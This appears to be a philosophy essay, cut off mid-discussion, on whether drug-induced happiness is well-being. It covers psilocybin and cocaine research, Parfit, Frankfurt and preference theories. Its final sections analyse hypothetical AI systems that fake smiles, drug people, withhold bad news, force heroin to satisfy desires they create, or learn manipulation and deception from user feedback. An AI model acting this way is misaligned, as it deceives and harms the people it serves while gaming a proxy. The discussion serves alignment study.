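*Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting* reports a trial in England with 60 people whose depression had not responded adequately to earlier treatment. They received a single 25-milligram dose of psilocybin or a placebo, along with psychological support. Three weeks later, the psilocybin group scored about 10 points lower on a 60-point depression scale, and the difference remained at six weeks. This is a large effect, but people can usually tell whether they have taken that much psilocybin, so their expectations may have contributed to it. The researchers designed the trial to find out whether a larger one was feasible.

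Someone can also become less depressed without becoming happy. *Well-being as a primary endpoint in clinical trials* discusses a 2021 trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram, an SSRI. After six weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly on the trial's main measure of depression, but the psilocybin group did better on a measure of well-being. This evidence is weaker than it would be if well-being had been the trial's main outcome.

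Some benefits seem to last much longer. *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry*, a review of evidence from 2025 and 2026, describes a 52-week follow-up in which the antidepressant benefits lasted longer for people who had taken one 25-milligram dose than for those who had taken less. In a small study without a control group, many military veterans with severe depression were still better after 12 months. *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer* describes an older trial in which participants' average distress score fell from about 16 to 4 within eight months and was about 7 after four and a half years. At least 71 percent rated the session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives. Everyone in that trial eventually received psilocybin, so we can't compare them with untreated patients.

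There is less evidence about lasting well-being. In *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing*, people who attended a guided retreat reported large improvements, most of which lasted for 12 months. These improvements were associated with feeling more connected, but the study had no control group, and people who choose to go on a retreat probably expect it to help. According to *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use*, a survey of 2,833 psilocybin users found that gains in spiritual well-being persisted for two to three months among white participants but weakened among participants of colour. So psilocybin can probably relieve some people's depression for months, but it is less certain that it makes people happier for that long.

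Jerotic (2025), in *Is there room for ethics of authenticity in psilocybin research?*, discusses evidence that a single dose of psilocybin can make healthy volunteers less neurotic and more agreeable, though he urges caution in interpreting it. If such changes make them happier, the drug will have left their bodies long before. A woman who is calmer in March because of a psilocybin session in October isn't intoxicated in March. The drug is a past cause of her happiness, as a pilgrimage or a long talk with her brother might have been.

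### Changing one feature at a time

We can find out which features of cocaine matter by changing them one at a time. Suppose Martin's high lasted for years but still made him indifferent to his sister's accident. He would be happy in the psychological sense on most theories, but we would pity him, as we pity the parent in Morioka's example. Now suppose the high left him fully responsive to events but still lasted only half an hour. It would be like the lift some people get from a glass of champagne, with little wrong with it except that it was too short to make him happy this year. Finally, suppose the high lasted for years and left him responsive, but he regretted taking the drug whenever he was sober. We could call him happy and still doubt that the drug was good for him.

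A drug whose effects were lasting, responsive and endorsed by its sober users would be hard to distinguish from an antidepressant that works. A reader once asked Brink and another philosopher, Jyl Gentzler, about someone who had felt peace and purpose for fifty years only because of antidepressants. Gentzler replied that if this person had also formed good relationships, thought well and done some good in the world, she would not call the person's well-being fake, and the antidepressants would be irrelevant. She would judge differently if a drug had given a man the illusion of doing well while preventing him from doing anything worthwhile. A hedonist about well-being would judge both lives only by how they felt.

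## Is drug happiness something people want?

According to desire theories of well-being, Martin's high is good for him if he wants it, even if his friends find it shallow. But some drugs create the desires they satisfy. People also want a drug at night and regret taking it in the morning, so a desire theorist has to say which of these desires count.

### Parfit's addictive drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You never have to wait, because you have a lifetime's supply. The injection isn't pleasant or painful either, and you otherwise spend your days as before.

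Parfit uses this case to argue against what he calls Summative theories, which add up a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtract the frustrated ones. Suppose your ordinary desires about your life come to +5 a day, the morning desire has a strength of 10, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2.

| Daily score | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desires | +5 | +5 |
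| Desire for the injection | none | +10 |
| Wish not to be an addict | +2 | −2 |
| Sum of all desires | +7 | +13 |
| Wish about addiction alone | +2 | −2 |

If we add up all your desires, the injections nearly double the value of your days, although you feel no better and achieve nothing more. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers Global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You took the morning desires into account when you decided that you would rather not be an addict, so a Global theorist doesn't count them again. Under a Global theory, the drug therefore makes your life worse on the figures above, but it would make your life better if you preferred, on the whole, to be addicted.

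Parfit argues against rescuing the Summative theory by ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain would prefer not to have her intense desire for the pain to stop. If we ignored that desire, we would have to say that the pain isn't bad for her.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that Parfit's case is possible. You want the injection, know you are getting it, and still want it while you get it. It is hard to imagine feeling no pleasure in those circumstances, and on Parfit's own account an experience you want while having it is pleasant. But if the injections are pleasant, your "addiction" resembles a daily craving for coffee, and it is no longer obvious what is wrong with it. Heathwood compares your wish to be rid of it to the scruples of someone whose severe religious upbringing has turned her against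 innocent pleasures. She would do best to lose the scruples, but if she can't, she should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker discomfort of disapproving of them.

Rats kept returning to a rod that gave them painful shocks, which suggests that an animal can want something without liking it. This is some evidence against Heathwood's first point. But his argument concerns desires that last through the experience, and nobody knows whether the rats still wanted the shock while it was happening.

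Real cocaine gives pleasure, and its users can't always get it. Suppose Martin comes to crave it every day with a strength of 10 but can afford it only on Fridays. Each week, his one satisfied craving counts for +10 and his six unsatisfied cravings count for −60, so a Summative theorist would agree that the drug is bad for him. But on the same theory, a friend could fix this by paying for the drug on the other six days, and most people would not call that helping him.

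### Willing and unwilling addicts

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described more exactly what is wrong when people take a drug against their own wishes. Besides wanting to do things, people have desires about their desires. Wanting cocaine is a first-order desire, and wanting to be free of that craving is a second-order desire. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He illustrates it with three addicts:

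- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants the desire to abstain to win, but the craving moves him anyway.
- The wanton addict has the same craving and doesn't care whether it moves him.
- The willing addict is delighted with his craving. If it faded, according to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back.

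According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), Frankfurt denies that the unwilling addict has free will because she can't make the desire she prefers the one that moves her. She still acts on a desire of her own whatever she does. The willing addict's will isn't free either, because he would take the drug even if he hated the craving. But since he wants the craving to move him, Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will" (quoted in Pomona College course notes).

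Frankfurt was writing about freedom and what makes someone a person, not about well-being, but a desire theorist can borrow from him and say that satisfying a desire benefits people only if they want that desire to move them. On this view, the unwilling addict gains nothing by satisfying his craving. The view also avoids Parfit's objection about pain, because a woman with a broken leg would rather not have a desperate desire for relief, but since she has it, she wants it to move her to call a doctor.

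Neither Frankfurt's view nor a Global theory excludes the willing addict. Imagine that Martin comes to live for cocaine. He has thought about it, is glad that he craves it, and would pay to have the craving restored if he lost it. His desires agree at every level, as Frankfurt requires, and he prefers this life as a whole, as a Global theory requires. The drug may have produced his approval, but parents usually approve of loving their children only after having them, and we don't discount their approval because the children caused it.

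The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are simply more desires, and asked why they should have any special authority. The religious woman illustrates his point, since her disapproval of her pleasures may be less sensible than her desire for them. The difficulty in Martin's present life is more ordinary. He is glad to want cocaine on Friday night but wishes he didn't on Saturday morning, so he is a willing user for only part of the week.

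### What would he want if he knew more?

People sometimes want a thing only because they are mistaken about it, so many philosophers identify a person's good with what he would want if he were better informed. Parfit quotes an early version by the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, on which a man's good is what he would now seek if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick went on to reject this view. The American philosopher Richard Brandt offered another version in 1979. According to Griffin (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness*, a desire is informed in Brandt's sense if it exists when the person is aware of all the relevant facts and makes no logical error.

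Peter Railton, also an American philosopher, refined this idea in 1986 by asking what a fully informed version of the person would want his actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk, not knowing that dehydration is the cause of his discomfort. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to choose clear fluids, because milk is hard to digest in his condition. Similarly, a fully informed Martin might feel no craving for the drug himself, but he would be advising a man who does, and might want that man to cut down gradually rather than stop at once. Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, is similar.

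Information would remove some desires for cocaine. If Martin takes it because he thinks it will make him charming enough to win his wife back, he might lose interest when he learns that it won't. Other desires would survive. Griffin repeats John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. The man accepts that nobody is interested and that the figures are useless, and he makes no logical error. Griffin thinks that satisfying this obsession would not in itself improve the man's life. A willing addict who is fully informed about cocaine and still wants it is in much the same position, except that he gets pleasure from what he wants.

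We could require more than information, for instance that people form their desires with a proper appreciation of what they desire. Griffin points out that what people desire then matters much more, and the fact that they desire it matters much less. If we reject the informed addict's desire because a life on cocaine isn't worth wanting, we have already decided what a good life is without relying on what he desires.

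### Who should judge?

An informed judge of a cocaine high would have to know what it is like. Before Martin first tried cocaine, he could have read about euphoria, but he had never felt this kind. While he is high, he knows how it feels but is in no state to weigh it against Saturday. If he gives it up and recovers, he will have known life with the drug and without it. Even then, he may remember what he lost more clearly than the pleasure, or he may still crave the drug and remember mostly the pleasure.

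Mill's test for higher pleasures has the same problem. It relies on the preferences of people who know both of the pleasures being compared, and people who know cocaine well may also crave it. We also can't imagine one ideal judge with everybody's advantages, because she would have to be new to the drug to know how it seems to a beginner and also have used it for ten years to know how it seems by then.

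Heathwood's example of an unfamiliar cuisine shows that we can't always trust the preferences a person has before trying something, even though, as with a drug, the experience hasn't yet interfered with them. Suppose you don't want to try the cuisine and prefer your usual food, which barely excites you, but you would love the new food if you tried it. Judging by your present preferences, you should stay with the usual food, but it seems clear that you would have a better dinner at the new place. Anyone who trusts the later preference about dinner but not about cocaine needs to identify a difference between the two cases other than the change in what the person wants.

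Parfit discusses a choice between going to a party and staying at home with *King Lear*. Whichever he chose, he would never regret it. If the absence of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. He therefore compares how glad he would be in each case. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, the evening with the play is better. This method is awkward for drugs, because a drug that made people extremely glad to have taken it would rate highly.

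Heathwood illustrates the difficulty with an offer from an eccentric billionaire. You would move permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, live among people you don't want to know, and do a job that doesn't interest you. A pill would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life, and you would then get far more of what you wanted than you do now. Most people with a tolerable life would refuse at once. Heathwood would refuse too, but he concludes that he would be better off accepting, because he thinks we should judge each life by the desires the person would have while living it. He doesn't think refusing is irrational, since people may have reasons to reject what is best for them.

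The alternative is to judge both lives by the desires you actually have. That explains the refusal, but it also has the strange result that the new life would have been worse for you if you turn down the pill, yet is better for you if you take it, because the pill changes your actual desires. We could instead judge by earlier desires alone, but Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, rejects arguments that appeal to what dementia patients used to want in order to show that it is now in their interests to die. If she is right, the fact that Martin at twenty would have been appalled by his Fridays doesn't show that they are bad for him at forty-five.

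In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul considers such choices from the chooser's point of view. Some experiences teach you something you could not have learned without having them, and some also change what you care about most. Paul imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. You can't imagine beforehand what the life would be like, and their enthusiasm may itself be a result of the change. Paul argues that you can't make such a choice rationally in the usual way, by imagining how each outcome would be for you and picking the one you prefer. You might still choose based on whether you want to discover what you would become.

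Most people who try a single line of cocaine probably learn how it feels without changing what they care about. Ten years of addiction may change that too. We also have more evidence about cocaine than about becoming a vampire, Paul's example, because former users can describe what happened to their work and families, and others can check what they say. A cautious person can refuse cocaine because of the risk of addiction without imagining the high. Paul's argument is stronger against someone who expects to work out by imagination alone whether a permanently altered brain would suit her. It shows that she can't find out this way, but one life may still be better than the other.

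### Cocaine or five dollars

Researchers have watched what drug users choose. Carl Hart, a psychologist at Columbia University, ran many of the best-known experiments. *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (Hart and colleagues, 2000) studied six experienced cocaine smokers living in a hospital. In each session they smoked a sample dose, then had five chances to choose between that dose and an alternative worth $5, either cash or a merchandise voucher depending on the session. They chose cocaine more often as the dose rose from zero to 50 milligrams, and less often when the alternative was cash than when it was a voucher.

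Hart's memoir *High Price*, excerpted in WNYC's *Poverty, Race and Addiction* (2013), describes a participant in a similar experiment, a 39-year-old street bookseller who smoked crack four or five times a week. He took a sample hit and lay back smiling, and about fifteen minutes later he politely chose $5 over another hit. The dose was low, and he knew from the sample what he was giving up. The volunteers typically spent $100 to $500 a week on crack. None was seeking treatment, because Hart's team thought it unethical to give cocaine to anyone who wanted to quit.

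In Tierney's *The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts*, a *New York Times* article about Hart's work, participants usually kept smoking when the dose was fairly high. Tierney adds that when Hart raised the alternative to $20, "every single addict" took the cash, whether the drug was crack or methamphetamine. But in a published experiment from Hart's laboratory, users offered $20 still sometimes chose the drug. *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans* (Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues, 2012) describes 13 male methamphetamine users who received a drug to snort and some money on one day. The next day they had ten chances to earn a tenth of either by pressing a button an increasing number of times. The seven men who could earn $5 chose the drug 41 percent of the time, and the six who could earn $20 chose it 17 percent of the time.

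The two groups of men did not differ in how they rated the drugs' effects. They rated their liking for the larger dose of methamphetamine at 2.8 on average, on a scale from −4 to +4. So the larger sum seems to have changed what the men chose without any difference in how much they enjoyed the drug, although a difference could easily go undetected in groups of six and seven. The men also made their choices the day after their sample, when those who had taken the larger dose of methamphetamine felt less content than after a placebo.

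In several studies, offering users more money did not reduce how often they chose smoked or injected cocaine. In *Development of a translational model to screen medications*, however, eight people with cocaine use disorder chose between injected cocaine and one cent, $1 or $3, and their choices varied systematically with both the dose and the amount of money. *Alternative reinforcer response cost impacts cocaine choice in humans* (2012) reports that users chose cocaine less often when they had to work less for the alternative than for the drug.

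These results are good evidence that people addicted to cocaine will sometimes turn down a dose. They are much weaker evidence about how much users value the high, since the bookseller was giving up only one small hit.

### Paying people to abstain

Contingency management is a treatment that applies the same principle outside the laboratory. Patients give urine samples several times a week and earn a reward for each one that shows no sign of the drug. *Decisional incentive sensitivity is linked to contingency management outcome* describes a schedule in which the first cocaine-free sample earned $2.50 in vouchers and each later one earned $1.25 more than the last, with a $10 bonus for every three in a row. Someone who passed all 36 tests in 12 weeks would earn $997.50. By the end, a clean sample was worth $46.25 before any bonus, which made a lapse expensive.

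In an early trial reported in 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 cocaine-dependent adults the same counselling for 24 weeks. Half of them could also earn vouchers during the first 12 weeks. Of those offered vouchers, 75 percent completed the treatment, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Participants' longest unbroken periods of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6.0 weeks without.

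Much smaller rewards may work too. *Contingency management is effective in promoting abstinence and retention in treatment* describes a trial in Brazil with crack users who had responded poorly to the same treatment without vouchers. Vouchers started at about $1.25, and participants could earn at most about $225 over 12 weeks. The trial found that the vouchers helped people abstain and stay in treatment. But the participants had come back for a second attempt, so they may have been readier to stop than those who didn't return.

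Results with other drugs and other groups are mixed. The review *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* includes a trial that assigned 202 people taking Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction, to rewards, cognitive behavioural therapy, both or neither. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of consecutive opioid-free samples they gave. In a smaller trial with 12 people, high-value cheques produced more abstinence than high-value vouchers, which fits Hart's finding that cash competes with drugs better than merchandise does.

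Most patients in these trials had come for treatment, so they probably already wanted to stop using cocaine. Their willingness to abstain for a few dollars is therefore weak evidence that they never valued it highly. The voucher may help an unwilling addict act on the desire he endorses instead of his craving. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* suggests that offering a concrete, immediate alternative prompts people to deliberate and makes that alternative easier to keep in mind. If so, patients' choices in the trials may be closer to what they want on reflection than their choices on the street. This remains a hypothesis, and the vouchers might work simply because people like being paid.

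### Why a choice is weak evidence of what someone values

A person who takes the money hasn't necessarily turned down the drug. Wesley, Lohrenz and colleagues (2014), in *Choosing Money over Drugs*, point out that users may choose money in order to buy cocaine later. This might help explain why Hart's participants gave up more cocaine for cash than for vouchers. People's choices also depend on what they expect after the experiment. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes a study in which participants chose between money and the opioid hydromorphone. When the researchers told them they could have free hydromorphone after the session, they chose it less often during the session because they could take the money and still get the drug, not because they liked it less.

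The options people have outside the laboratory matter even more. Hart told Tierney that for someone in a poor neighbourhood with few alternatives, there is "a certain rationality" in taking a drug that gives temporary pleasure. That person's daily use might show that cocaine is his best available option, but not that he prefers it to a job he likes or to seeing his children. Conversely, a man who takes the $5 in a quiet hospital ward might choose differently at a party where his friends are passing the pipe.

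Selection also biases the evidence, because Hart's team excluded people who wanted to quit, while clinics mostly see people who do. We could not learn what a typical user wants by averaging the two groups.

Even a complete record of someone's choices would not show whether they want to have the desires they act on, which Frankfurt thought important. This omission affects anyone who infers preferences from behaviour, including the designers of AI systems that do so. If Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts were in Hart's laboratory with equally strong cravings, both might press the button for cocaine every time, though one would be delighted to want it and the other would strongly wish not to. We would have to ask them to find out which was which, and Martin's answer would depend on whether we asked on Friday or on Saturday.

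## What happens when happiness is made the goal of an AI system?

Anyone who builds an AI system to make people happy also decides, knowingly or not, whether it may use drugs to do so. They may make that decision through a definition of happiness, the examples the system learns from, or the signal that rewards it. Each of these can give the wrong result for a drug high.

### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted very capable machines to love all humans. He distrusted fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots, because a clever machine could look for loopholes in them. He suggested that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines and use it to reinforce their behaviour, so that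 the machines would tend to repeat whatever made people happy.

Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers. He warned that a machine rewarded for average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, and he wanted it to act like a mother who gives most attention to the child who needs it most. But a smile is only a measurable proxy that usually accompanies happiness. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a much more powerful one could fix people's faces in permanent smiles, or fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Rewarding the machine for pleasure instead would remove its reason to fake smiles, but giving people drugs would then be an obvious way to earn the reward.

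In 2003, on a mailing list about advanced AI, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that "euphoride", apparently an imaginary euphoric drug, would meet the goal of a machine trained on happy faces and voices. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, friends, freedom and a worthwhile job, and unhappy when they are lonely, hungry or addicted to drugs. Hibbard added that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but has never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

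This is a fair reply about cocaine, which makes many people miserable in the end, but Hibbard's example of his wife is less reassuring. He wants *her* to be happy, and he can tell from her voice that she is. A machine that wanted only the sound might understand what makes a marriage happy and still prefer a tape recording. Hibbard expects simple values to grow richer as a mind learns, the way a baby's attachment to warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. But babies inherit brains that develop this way, and a machine's designers would have to work out how to make its values develop similarly.

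### Giving more weight to the long term

In his 2004 revision, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard says that powerful machines should give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that they don't provide immediate pleasure at the cost of later unhappiness. We can apply this to Martin's Friday, using the earlier figures. The high contributes +4 in the first half-hour, and the comedown −1.5 in each of the next six. If the machine multiplies what happens later by a factor γ (gamma) for each half-hour of delay, the value of the cocaine is

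*V* = 4 − 1.5(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶).

If the machine gives the future little weight (γ = 0.5), cocaine scores about +2.5, so the machine would choose it. If it gives the future full weight (γ = 1), cocaine scores −5, so the machine would reject it. But a drug with no comedown scores +4 whatever γ is, and the score of a permanent high rises with γ. Hibbard's revision therefore deals with drugs that make people feel worse later, but if happiness is just pleasure, it raises the score of the rewired brains of 2008.

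In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) treats happiness as more than pleasure and says machines should value people's expressions of long-term life satisfaction. He cites Viktor Frankl's "paradox of hedonism", the idea that people who strive for immediate pleasure don't find happiness, while those with a purpose beyond their own pleasure do.

Robin Lee Powell, a member of the mailing list, objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied in an email of 8 June 2006 that one form of happiness "is not drug-induced ecstasy". Powell said that permanently active pleasure centres *are* long-term satisfaction, and that if they weren't, the machine could use the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise this as life satisfaction, which they recognise in people who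 are active, love someone, do meaningful work and have intelligent conversations.

Powell has a good objection to life satisfaction, in the psychological sense, as a goal, since a machine might change people's attitudes to their lives as easily as it changed their moods. Hibbard avoids the objection by including love, work and conversation, which aren't attitudes and which someone could be satisfied without. He seems to have moved to an objective list, or to something like eudaimonia, while still calling the goal happiness. It may well be a better goal, but the machine now has to identify which work is meaningful.

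### The dilemma of "true happiness"

Yudkowsky thinks that people who keep amending the goal in this way face a dilemma:

1. If "happiness" means ordinary psychological happiness, a machine that pursues nothing else may drug people, rewire their brains or tell them comforting lies.
2. If "happiness" excludes every case we would object to, it has become another word for "good", and we still have to tell the machine what is good.

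One might reply to the first part that people would be unhappy if they saw a machine doing terrible things, so a machine whose goal was happiness wouldn't do them. Yudkowsky answers with a story. Your daughter has left on a spaceship, travelling at nearly the speed of light, to help found a distant colony. You are proud of her, but a little sad that you will almost certainly never hear from her again. Then the ship is destroyed and everyone on board dies, but your feelings don't change because you don't know. If the machine knows, and its only goal is your happiness, it has every reason not to tell you.

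Yudkowsky considers it an extreme case of the No True Scotsman fallacy to say that your happiness stopped being true happiness when the ship was lost, because whether you were happy would then depend on an event light years away. He is right about happiness in the psychological sense, but well-being may depend on such events. Sumner, who counts happiness as well-being only if it is informed, could say that you are as happy as before but that your happiness no longer counts as well-being.

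The dilemma therefore omits the possibility that a designer could aim at happiness that meets stated conditions, such as being informed, without using "happiness" to mean "good". For example, a crowd might delight in the execution of a man they knew to be innocent, and their delight could be fully informed even though the execution was not right.

The designer still has to find enough conditions in practice. Requiring that happiness be informed rules out lying about the colony ship, but not a harmless drug that people knowingly take. Requiring that joy fit the facts might rule out the drug, and perhaps some antidepressants too. Conditions can also have side effects. Hibbard proposed in 2004 that machines might count everyone who had died as maximally unhappy, to stop them from causing the deaths of unhappy people. A machine with this goal would have a strong reason to prolong the life of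 a dying woman who had refused further treatment, and to keep her cheerful with drugs.

### Why examples don't settle the boundary

Designers might train the machine on examples of happiness instead of defining it. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrates a problem with this approach using a story that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise photographs of camouflaged tanks in forests. It correctly sorted photographs it had never seen, so they sent it to the Pentagon, where it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs had all come from cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds rather than tanks.

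A small example shows how this could happen with drugs. Suppose we describe someone's state by three yes-or-no features: whether she feels good, whether she will endorse the feeling later, and whether a drug caused it. These features have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them "happy" or "not happy". If our examples cover all four combinations without a drug and none with one, 2⁴ = 16 of these labelings fit every example, including one that counts every drug-caused state as happiness and one that counts none.

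Yudkowsky calculates that a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort such images into smiles and everything else. Many of these would fit any realistic set of training examples, and which one a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. We can include cocaine in the examples because we know about it, but we can't include every drug or brain alteration that a more inventive machine might discover.

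Yudkowsky also thinks that the boundary of a concept like "smile" depends on how we want to use it. Hibbard finds it obvious that a microscopic smiley face isn't a smile because he is thinking about what his machine should produce. Someone classifying works of art might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling. The boundary of "happy" can also depend on its use. A doctor's notes might correctly record that Martin felt happy after taking cocaine, but a machine trained on those notes to report on a town's happiness might learn to count the effects of cocaine as happiness, which would be wrong for that purpose.

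### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on stupidity

In an email of 5 June 2006, Hibbard says that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognise human expressions better than people do, and tiny smiley faces won't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accuses Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

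In their exchange of 15 June 2006, Yudkowsky accepts that the machine could tell the two apart, as even a simple program can tell that two pictures differ, but he questions whether it would put them in different categories. A stamp collector can see that a forgery differs from the original and still want both for her album. Hibbard agrees that "classify" is the better word, but says people constantly agree on how to classify things, and a machine could learn to agree with them if its training rewarded agreement.

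Hibbard's 2004 design has two layers. One learns to recognise happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. The other learns how to act, reinforced by the happiness the machine recognises. Hibbard also gave up his earlier idea of building in the recognition permanently, because people and their ways of expressing happiness will change.

Yudkowsky objects that Hibbard's proposal only moves the problem to the concept of agreement. The machine might mass-produce things it classified as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" He assumes that the machine would misunderstand agreement, and Hibbard could reply that nearly everyone agrees on what a person is.

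This defence is weaker for drugs. Hibbard claims only that the machine will match people's judgements where they broadly agree, and we have no good evidence that they agree about whether a cocaine high is happiness. A machine that sought agreement could follow the majority or leave such cases alone. It could also increase agreement by persuading people that drugged happiness is genuine, even if it understood their views correctly.

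### Do language models answer the argument?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on vast amounts of human writing and can discuss happiness sensibly. One critic of Yudkowsky's argument asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces example and reported that it answered correctly.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute never thought an advanced AI would be unable to *understand* human values. But he says they did expect it to be hard to produce a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, in a form that people can consult. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said.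 Barnett concludes that this part of the problem is easier than they had suggested, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Knowing what people mean by happiness is different from pursuing it. A cocaine dealer may know better than a doctor what the drug will do to a customer's marriage, and sell it anyway. An AI system might correctly predict that Martin's sister would be horrified to find him permanently drugged, and even tell us so when asked, without acting any differently. If Anyone Builds It's *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* describes a machine whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. The machine understands happiness and why it appeals to people, but this gives it no motive to promote happiness instead of making cubes.

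Loosemore, in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, doubts that a superintelligent machine would try to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring them to enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine. We would think a person who proposed this was insane, and he asks why we should consider a machine with the same plan superintelligent. This is a strong objection if the machine is trying to do what its designers meant, because the plan would then be a mistake. But if training has given the machine only the aim of raising some measure of happiness, the plan may be an efficient way to pursue that aim.

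Barnett's argument weakens the case in *Magical Categories*. Language models have learned many human concepts without anyone defining them, and those available in 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4. But a model that judges ordinary outcomes well could still go wrong when another system searches for whatever the model will rate highest. A description of a drugged population as "people who report deep and lasting contentment" might score very well. And if a model judges about as well as people do, its judgments about cocaine will be as uncertain as theirs. Its output might correctly state that the high is pleasant and that philosophers disagree about whether it is happiness, but a system that maximises happiness needs a numerical score for the high.

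### Learning from what people choose

Designers could also try to infer what people value from their behaviour, but this can go wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that assumes people choose what they value most might predict his smoking perfectly, yet wrongly conclude that he values smoking more than being a non-smoker.

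Evans and colleagues consider people who discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that. A common formula gives the present value of a reward *U* after a delay *d* as *U*/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose cocaine on Friday is worth 6 to Martin, a good Saturday is worth 10, and *k* is 1 per day. On Monday, the cocaine is worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the good Saturday is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, so he plans to stay sober. On Friday night, the cocaine is worth 6 and the good Saturday is worth 10/2 = 5, so he takes the drug.

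A system that ignored this pattern would infer from Martin's Fridays that he valued the cocaine more, but a system that accounted for the pattern could infer that he valued the good Saturday more, especially if it had evidence that he planned to avoid the party. Evans and colleagues tested their method on simple stories about choosing somewhere to eat. In one, a person heading for a vegetarian café gives in to temptation when passing a doughnut shop, while someone more self-aware takes a longer route to avoid it. People who read such stories made inferences broadly similar to the program's.

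This early work shows that a system can allow for a weakness that its designers have described to it. It is harder to work out from behaviour alone which of someone's choices come from weakness. A system that treated every addict as giving in to temptation would be wrong about Frankfurt's willing addict.

#### An AI that creates the desire

Stuart Armstrong described a different failure in *Heroin model* (2016), a short theoretical example that also predates today's AI assistants. An AI whose goal is to satisfy a man's preferences must either force heroin on him or leave him alone. He will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on him, and mildly avoid the drug if it doesn't. The AI assumes that it can't change his preferences, and it concludes that he has one conditional preference: he strongly wants heroin if he has been given it, and mildly wants to avoid it if he hasn't.

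Forcing heroin on him then satisfies a strong desire, which scores 2, while leaving him alone satisfies a mild one, which scores 1. So the AI forces the heroin on him. It has predicted his behaviour correctly, and it doesn't count this as manipulation, because it treats him as having had the conditional preference all along. Like the injections in Parfit's example, the heroin satisfies a desire he would not otherwise have had.

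We could tell the AI to ignore every desire it causes, but then it would also ignore people's love of a cuisine or a sport that it had introduced them to. Armstrong's AI seems wrong partly because it forces the drug on someone who would rather avoid it. Requiring the AI to respect people's present refusals would prevent that, but it wouldn't help Martin on Friday night, when he is asking for more.

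### Learning from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether asking people if they approve of what a system does is safer than guessing from their behaviour. They trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, played by other language models. The conversations included therapy-style chats, ticket-booking requests, political questions, and requests for advice on risky behaviour.

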